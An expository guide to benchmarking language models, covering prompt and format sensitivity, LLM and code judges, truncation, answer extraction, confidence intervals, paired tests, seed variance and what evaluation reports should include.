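Using a language model as the scorer raises the same problem again, because the judge also has a prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received every item under two differently worded instructions, and received each instruction twice. The researchers could then separate the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary inconsistency:

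effect of wording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time for identical prompts and 79.2% of the time for reworded ones. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

| Judge's task | Average effect of wording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
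| Decide whether a statement is correct | −5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | −3.4 points |

After the researchers allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer, only the first two effects were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important. Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a rating more ways to change. Reducing the scale to high and low shrank the effect by 59%.

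Bellibatlu and colleagues' work doesn't overturn Hua and colleagues' earlier result, though they present it partly as a reply. In their four tasks, the judge never gets a reference answer, and having one made judging much more reliable in Chandak and colleagues' tests. Hua and colleagues also kept their judge's instructions almost the same throughout each dataset, so rewording couldn't have added to the variation between templates. When they replaced the judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.955 to 0.962. Neither paper tests how rewording the instructions affects a judge that has the reference answer.

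### Judges that read code

Judges have more trouble with code when they have no tests or reference solution. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages. They changed the programs' appearance but not their behavior, and asked six models whether each program was correct.

All six judges were affected. When the researchers added comments that described the wrong task, the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. Adding the comment "correct code" made judges accept more programs. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 83.3% of correct Python programs instead of 49.0%, but also 41.9% of incorrect ones instead of 16.5%. Longer programs tended to get better verdicts. When the researchers added eight unused functions to each program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of incorrect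 Python programs, up from 36.5%.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before deciding reduced the average shift from 8.4 points to 4.1 on incorrect programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. However, it also accepted fewer of the unaltered correct programs, 63.8% compared with 79.7%.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result matters for comparisons of prompt formats, because a prompt that leads a model to write more comments or longer programs could raise a judge's score without improving the code. HumanEval and HumanEval-X come with tests, so evaluators have little reason to use a judge to check whether a program works.

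### First, read the failed replies

Evaluators can usually find the cause of a swing with four checks, in this order: read the failed replies, measure how many hit the length limit, score the same replies with a second rule, and then vary the prompt. The early checks take little computing time and can catch mistakes that would make the later results misleading.

The most useful replies to read are those to questions the model got right in one format and wrong in the other. The evaluator can sort each failure into one of four groups: a wrong answer, a correct answer that the rule missed, a reply that stopped too soon, or a complete reply with no answer. For coding problems, the evaluator should also look for programs that won't parse and functions with the wrong name. If none of 30 randomly chosen failures is a scoring mistake, such mistakes probably make up less than 10% of all failures.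 Reading a few replies marked correct also helps, because a loose rule can accept an answer that the model mentioned and then rejected.

The share of unreadable replies should be calculated separately for each model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a text pattern failed to find an answer in 0.1% of Gemma-3 27B's replies on MMLU, 2.6% of Llama-3 8B's and 21.8% of Llama-3 3B's. Comparing the two Llama models would partly measure how well their replies fit the pattern.

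How the harness treats unreadable replies can matter even more. On one cybersecurity task, Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) notes that the score is 100% if the harness leaves out unreadable replies and 0.2% if it counts them as wrong. Counting them as wrong is the safer default, as long as the report also gives their number.

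### Second, measure truncation

A format that leads a model to write longer replies can lower its score just because more of them hit the length limit. The table gives more results from the length-limit test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, which ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with the same prompts and extraction rule throughout. GSM8K illustrates the method well because every answer is a number that usually comes after several lines of working, although it tests neither general knowledge nor programming.

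| Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The 93-point difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from the token limit. An eight-token limit is unrealistic, but 256 tokens could seem reasonable to someone used to multiple-choice tests. The problem is worse for a model that writes out its reasoning before a separate final answer. With its reasoning mode on and a 256-token limit, Qwen3-8B used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

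The remedy is to raise the limit until almost no replies reach it and the score stops rising. This often adds fewer tokens than evaluators might expect, because most replies end on their own. In a related test, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average reply length only from 290 tokens to 293. The higher limit changed seven of the 1,319 answers but corrected none of the wrong ones.

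### Third, score the same replies again

Once the replies are complete, the evaluator should save them and apply a second extraction rule. Any difference between the two scores must then come from the scoring. *Inference for Reasoning Models* used this method to obtain the three scores mentioned earlier from one saved set of GSM8K replies.

| Extraction rule | Correct answers out of 1,319 | Accuracy |
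|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| Loose search for answer phrases or an equals sign | 720 | 54.6% |

The marker rule missed some replies in which the final number came later, while the loose rule was the one that picked up numbers from the working. Taking the last number did best here, but it would fail on replies that end with a check of the result or a comment containing another number. (The length test gave 92.0% with the same limit of 512 tokens, which is higher than all three scores here. Some other detail, perhaps the prompt or the exact rule, must have differed.)

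Macedo and colleagues' tests of saved translations show the same effect in code. The second rule can also introduce its own errors. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examines benchmarks with images and finds a scorer that raises one model's result by 22 points and lowers another's by 19. On 153 of 600 questions, this scorer read a Llama model's correct answer and then replaced it with a different option. On another benchmark, changing one character in the text pattern changed the score by 29.5 points.

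When two scoring rules disagree, the evaluator should read the replies on which they differ instead of choosing the rule that gives the higher score. If neither rule works well in every format, a judge given the reference answer is a good alternative. *The Format Tax* switched to such a judge for a set of mathematics problems after a manual check showed that its rule had missed correct answers in structured replies. It did not write a separate rule for each format because some rules might have been more lenient than others.

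### Last, vary the prompt

If the gap remains after these checks, the model's answers probably depend on the format. The evaluator can then change one part of the prompt at a time, such as the option labels or the heading, while keeping the questions, length limit and scoring rule the same. Running each prompt at least twice, as JudgeSense did for its judges, shows how much the answers change when the wording doesn't.

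The repeat is still necessary with greedy decoding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that switching the attention backend, a part of the software that runs the model, changed the text generated for 39–55% of prompts. The evaluator should therefore also keep the software and its settings fixed.

Here is an invented example in which a model answers 1,000 questions in plain text and in JSON.

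| Stage | Plain text | JSON | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 80.0% | 62.0% | 18.0 points |
| Higher length limit | 80.5% | 70.0% | 10.5 points |
| Better extraction rule | 81.0% | 78.5% | 2.5 points |

The length limit and the extraction rule caused 15.5 points of the original gap. The remaining 2.5 points may be an effect of JSON on the model's answers. But if rerunning the plain-text prompt also changes the score by 2 or 3 points, the evaluator has no good evidence that JSON made any difference.

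## Comparing models and reporting the result

Even with a sound prompt, length limit and extraction rule, one model can score higher than another by luck. A benchmark contains only some of the possible items, and the other model might have scored higher on a different set. A few short calculations can estimate how much luck is likely to affect the scores.

### The error range of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error estimates how far that score typically lies from the model's score on the whole pool:

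standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-14B solved 87.8% of HumanEval's 164 problems. The standard error is √(0.878 × 0.122/164) = 0.0256, or 2.6 points, so the 95% range is about ±5 points.

| Test | Items | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small MMLU subject | 100 | 77% | ±8.2 points |
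| HumanEval | 164 | 87.8% | ±5.0 points |
| Random sample of MMLU | 1,000 | 77% | ±2.6 points |
| Full MMLU test | 14,042 | 77% | ±0.7 points |

Halving the range takes four times as many items.

The formula is less reliable for small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulations with 100 items, its 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also works poorly for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that solves all 164 HumanEval problems gets a range of ±0, and one that solves 162 gets an upper limit of 100.5%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval is 97.7–100% for the perfect score and 95.7–99.7% for 162 problems. For Qwen3-14B it is 81.9–92.0%, close to the 82.8–92.8% from the simple formula,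 so the choice matters mainly for very high and very low scores.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The simple formula gave almost the same range in both cases, so its 95% ranges for the ten-template tests contained the true score only 51% of the time.

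Both translation benchmarks contain groups of related items. HumanEval-X has 3,280 possible translations across 20 directions, but they come from only 164 problems, and a model that misunderstands one problem may fail it in many directions. Miller accounts for the correlation within groups by using a clustered standard error, which works well only when there are many groups. HumanEval-X has enough, but the CodeXGLUE translation pairs come from only four software projects, too few to estimate how a model would do on code from another project.

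The range also covers only variation from the choice of items, not the effects of contamination, the prompt, the scoring function or the random seed used in training. For example, the two-point gap between sound ways of scoring Qwen3-14B on MMLU is almost three times the ±0.7 range for the full test.

### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models take different tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When both take the same test, this formula usually overstates the uncertainty, because the same items tend to be hard for both models. A paired comparison matches the two models' results item by item and uses only the items on which they differ.

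*Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book, compares Qwen3-14B with a compressed version that stores most weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The original solved 144 HumanEval problems (87.80%), and the compressed model solved 139 (84.76%). The formula for separate tests gives a loss of 3.0 ± 7.4 points.

The book's summary doesn't say which problems changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the compressed model lost eight problems and gained three.

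| | Compressed model passes | Compressed model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 136 | 8 |
| Original fails | 3 | 17 |

The 153 problems on which the two versions agree reveal nothing about which is better. On the other 11, if compression made no difference overall, each version would be equally likely to win, as in a coin toss. The exact two-sided test asks how often 11 tosses would split at least as unevenly as eight to three:

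*p* = 2 × [C(11, 8) + C(11, 9) + C(11, 10) + C(11, 11)] / 2¹¹ = 2 × 232/2,048 ≈ 0.23

A split this uneven would happen by chance almost a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that compression did any harm. The conclusion doesn't depend on the invented split. If the compressed model had lost five problems and gained none, *p* would be 0.063. If it had lost 20 and gained 15, *p* would be 0.50. With one attempt per problem, a HumanEval gap of five problems cannot reach the usual 5% threshold in this test. The gap must be at least six problems, or 3.7 points, and six is enough only if every disagreement goes the same way.

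This doesn't show that compression is harmless either. With the eight-to-three split, the 95% range for the change runs from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 0.9, and a 7-point loss might matter a great deal to a company. The book reports a single run of each version. In the same comparison with Mistral-7B, the compressed model solved five more problems than the original, which is another reason to treat a five-problem difference as weak evidence.

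BLEU doesn't mark items as right or wrong, so comparing models on CodeXGLUE needs a different approach. The evaluator can use the bootstrap, which draws 1,000 test methods at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates both models' BLEU on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences between the two scores gives the range for the true difference. This range will still be too narrow because many of the methods resemble one another.

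### Sampling several answers

Sampling a model's answers adds a second source of randomness to its score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between items data noise and the variation between answers to the same item prediction noise. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. Averaging several answers per item reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged.

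Wang compared models in pairs on many benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually the larger part once the comparison was paired. Averaging can therefore help a good deal. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, he estimates the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate error ranges, one answer | 11 points |
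| Separate error ranges, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise, even though repeated runs with greedy decoding usually give almost the same score. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of a single sampled answer is 1/4, of which 1/12 is data noise and 1/6 is prediction noise. Averaging four answers per question halves the total. With greedy decoding, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, so the total stays at 1/4, and all of it is now data noise, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce.

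With enough answers per item, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each question correctly. The difference is real, but few users would notice it. Evaluators should decide how large a lead must be to matter before they test for one.

That decision also determines how many items they need. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, his formula requires about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and about 2,180 for a two-point difference. MMLU meets both requirements, but HumanEval has too few questions for either.

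### Training seeds and early checkpoints

Researchers often use a benchmark to compare two ways of training a model. Chance in training then also affects the comparison, because the same method produces a slightly different model each time. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed for the initial weights.

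| Test | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Average 95% range from choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.75 points | ±4.0 points |
| MMLU, letter scoring | 25.9% | 0.49 points | ±0.7 points |
| MMLU, cloze scoring | 37.5% | 0.12 points | ±0.8 points |

On HumanEval, two training runs that differ only in their random seed would differ by about two points on average, and about one pair in 20 would differ by almost five. If a new training method gains three points in a single run, the seed could easily be the reason. Seed variation matters much less when choosing between two finished models, because its effect is already part of each model.

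Madaan and colleagues also found that cloze scoring tracks progress early in training far better than letter scoring. They measured how consistently scores rose from one checkpoint to the next, on a scale where 1 is a steady rise and 0 is no trend. Cloze scoring reached 0.95, while letter scoring reached only 0.09 because its scores stayed near 25% throughout. When the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its letter score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook its cloze score. Large finished models generally score higher with letter scoring. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 78.7% with letter scoring and 60.6% with cloze.

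The two methods still ranked finished models similarly, with a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models. Cloze scoring is therefore a good choice for comparing training recipes early on, and letter scoring for reporting the final model.

The paper also suggests replacing pass-or-fail results with probabilities. On HumanEval, scoring models by the probability they gave the reference solution raised the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation from 7 to 124. This ratio is a poor guide to a benchmark's usefulness, since it was 52 for letter-scored MMLU even though the models had learned almost nothing that the test could detect. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures signal across a population of models instead of from one model's score, which is better suited to comparing models.

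### One prompt, the best prompt or many

A significance test takes the prompt as fixed, but a different prompt can change which model scores higher. Here are invented MMLU scores for two models with three reasonable prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 80% | 78% |
| Second prompt | 79% | 83% |
| Third prompt | 78% | 70% |
| Average | 79% | 77% |
| Best | 80% | 83% |

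Model A scores higher with the standard prompt and on average across prompts, while model B scores higher when each model gets its best prompt. All three results are valid because they measure different things.

**Testing with one fixed prompt** shows which model does better with that prompt. It takes the least computing, anyone can repeat it, and the scores can be compared with published ones that used the same prompt. But the prompt may happen to suit one model, as JSON suited GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4 in He and colleagues' MMLU tests.

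**The best prompt for each model** shows how well each model can do once its prompt has been tuned, which is what a company building a product on one model needs to know. The evaluator must try the same number of prompts on every model and should choose the best ones on a separate set of items. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 2.3 points above the model's real level. A developer who tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a rival's can therefore report a two-point lead even when the models are equally good.

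**An average or range over many prompts** shows how a model does for users who word their requests differently. Of the three, it best supports a claim that one model is generally better. But it takes more computing, and the result depends on which prompts are in the set. An average can include layouts that nobody would use. FormatSpread reduces the computing needed to find the extremes of a range but doesn't measure how often users would encounter them.

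*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) called for evaluating models with many prompts. The largest collection of results from such evaluations is *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues. They took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, including the MMLU subjects, and varied the labels, order and separators of the answer options, the wording of the instructions and the number of examples. Together, these variations give more than 6,500 prompts per question. DOVE contains 250 million predictions by open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

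Changing the wording alone moved Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points, averaged over all the other prompt choices. The best prompt also differed between models. Greek letters were the best option labels for one model but only third best for Mistral. In 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects, Mistral's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts, so the standard prompt somewhat overstates this model's typical accuracy.

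DOVE's most extreme result, an OLMo model that scored between 1% and 99% on HellaSwag depending on the prompt, needs more caution. Some of DOVE's prompts put the correct option first in every question, which can greatly raise or lower the score of a model that favours one position. Each score also comes from only 100 questions, which adds chance variation to every range.

The dataset helps show how to choose a prompt using a limited number of predictions. Habba and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring complete prompt was unreliable until they had tens of millions of predictions. Choosing each part of the prompt separately worked better. They took the labels with the best average score, then the separator, and so on. Each of those averages draws on many more results than the score for any single prompt. Adding examples to the prompt also made scores steadier, although they still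 varied by more than 20 points on many datasets.

### Reducing the sensitivity

Another approach is to make the model's answers depend less on the prompt. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for doing this on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

Batch calibration measures how much a model favours each answer across a batch of items and subtracts that preference. It is unreliable when the correct answers are unbalanced. If 80% of them are "yes", the method wrongly subtracts a justified preference for "yes". Template ensembles average the probabilities over several formats, much as an evaluator can average over option orders. A small amount of extra training on data in varied formats did little to make models more consistent across formats.

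The scores of large commercial-scale models varied much less with format to begin with. The table shows the average gap between the best and worst format on ten of the tasks.

| Model | Ordinary few-shot prompt | Majority vote over formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 points | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 points | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

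On single tasks, the gap for the two larger models still reached 8–10 points. Majority voting narrowed the gap in 19 of 20 cases. A report should not compare a majority-vote score with another model's score from a single prompt, and the same applies to voting over option orders.

More extensive training helps, but models still score much worse with some prompt templates than with others. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four base models with up to 8 billion parameters on tasks written in many different ways, then tested them on new kinds of task. The simplest schedule, which used one prompt template per training batch, raised the smallest Llama model's score with its worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other, more complex methods were rarely better. With every method, a gap of 40–57% remained between the best and worst templates.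 The main score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so part of that gap may come from differences in wording rather than wrong answers.

The paper reports each model's best, worst and average scores, a good format for others to copy. A reader can see from these whether a model with a high average does well with every prompt or only with a few that suit it.

For most comparisons, a sensible compromise is to use one fixed prompt for the main result and about five ordinary alternatives as a check. If the same model leads with every prompt, the choice of prompt probably doesn't explain the lead. If the leader changes, the report should present the models as close.

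### What to report

Every report should name the model and harness versions and give the full prompt, the decoding settings and the length limit. Miller suggests printing the number of items and the standard error beside each score. For a comparison, he also suggests reporting the difference between the models' scores, its 95% confidence interval and the correlation between their results. Publishing the result for every item is better still, because readers can then run the paired test themselves.

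The rest depends on the benchmark. For MMLU, the report should include:

- whether the models answered the full test or a sample, and whether it was the original or a corrected version
- the scoring function, with the normalisation for cloze scoring or the extraction rule for written replies
- the number, source and order of the few-shot examples, and whether there was a chat template
- whether the total is an average over questions or over subjects
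- the share of unreadable replies or, for letter scoring, the combined probability of the four letters

For HumanEval:

- whether the tests came from HumanEval or HumanEval+
- *k*, the number of programs sampled per problem, and the temperature
- the extraction rule and any edits to the programs, such as added imports
- the share of programs that Python could parse and the share that hit the length limit
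- the test runner and its time limit

For CodeXGLUE:

- the task and, for translation, the direction
- the metric, the method of splitting code into tokens and, for CodeBLEU, the four weights
- whether the model trained on the benchmark's own pairs or only received a prompt
- the score from copying the input unchanged
- whether the harness removed explanations and code fences before scoring

For HumanEval-X:

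- a separate score for each direction
- whether the score is pass@k or text overlap
- whether the prompt included the docstring and the target declaration
- the compiler or interpreter version for each language
- the share of translations that failed to compile, separately from those that gave wrong outputs

### Judging a two-point lead

Suppose a company announces that its model A beats model B by two points on both HumanEval and MMLU. The figures in this example are invented.

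On HumanEval, A solves 148 problems (90.2%) and B solves 145 (88.4%). Even if A solved every problem that B did, plus three more, *p* would be 0.25. A reader can therefore dismiss this half of the claim without more data.

On MMLU, model A scores 79.0% and model B scores 77.0%, a difference of 2.0 points. The formula for separate tests gives a range of ±1.0 around that difference, and a paired comparison would probably narrow it. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain A's lead. A faulty answer key is also unlikely to explain it, since both models were scored with the same key.

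The scoring method is a much more likely cause. A footnote shows that A was given no examples and wrote out its answers, while B was given five examples and tested with letter scoring, and that B's figure comes from its developer's own report. We therefore can't tell from the published figures which model is better.

An independent evaluator then runs both models with the same harness, letter scoring and five examples. After checking some replies by hand, she finds that A scores 78.6% and B 77.3%. Only one model is right on 2,000 of the questions, A on 1,091 and B on 909. A therefore leads by 1.3 points, with a paired range of ±0.6. With four other ordinary prompts, A's lead is 1.6, 0.9, 1.5 and −0.3 points. Its average lead over all five prompts is 1.0 points.

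The evidence now supports a smaller claim, that A scores about one point higher than B on MMLU with most ordinary prompts. It doesn't show that A knows more, because A may have seen more of the questions in training. Someone choosing between the two models would learn more from testing both on 200 examples of their own work than from the one-point difference.
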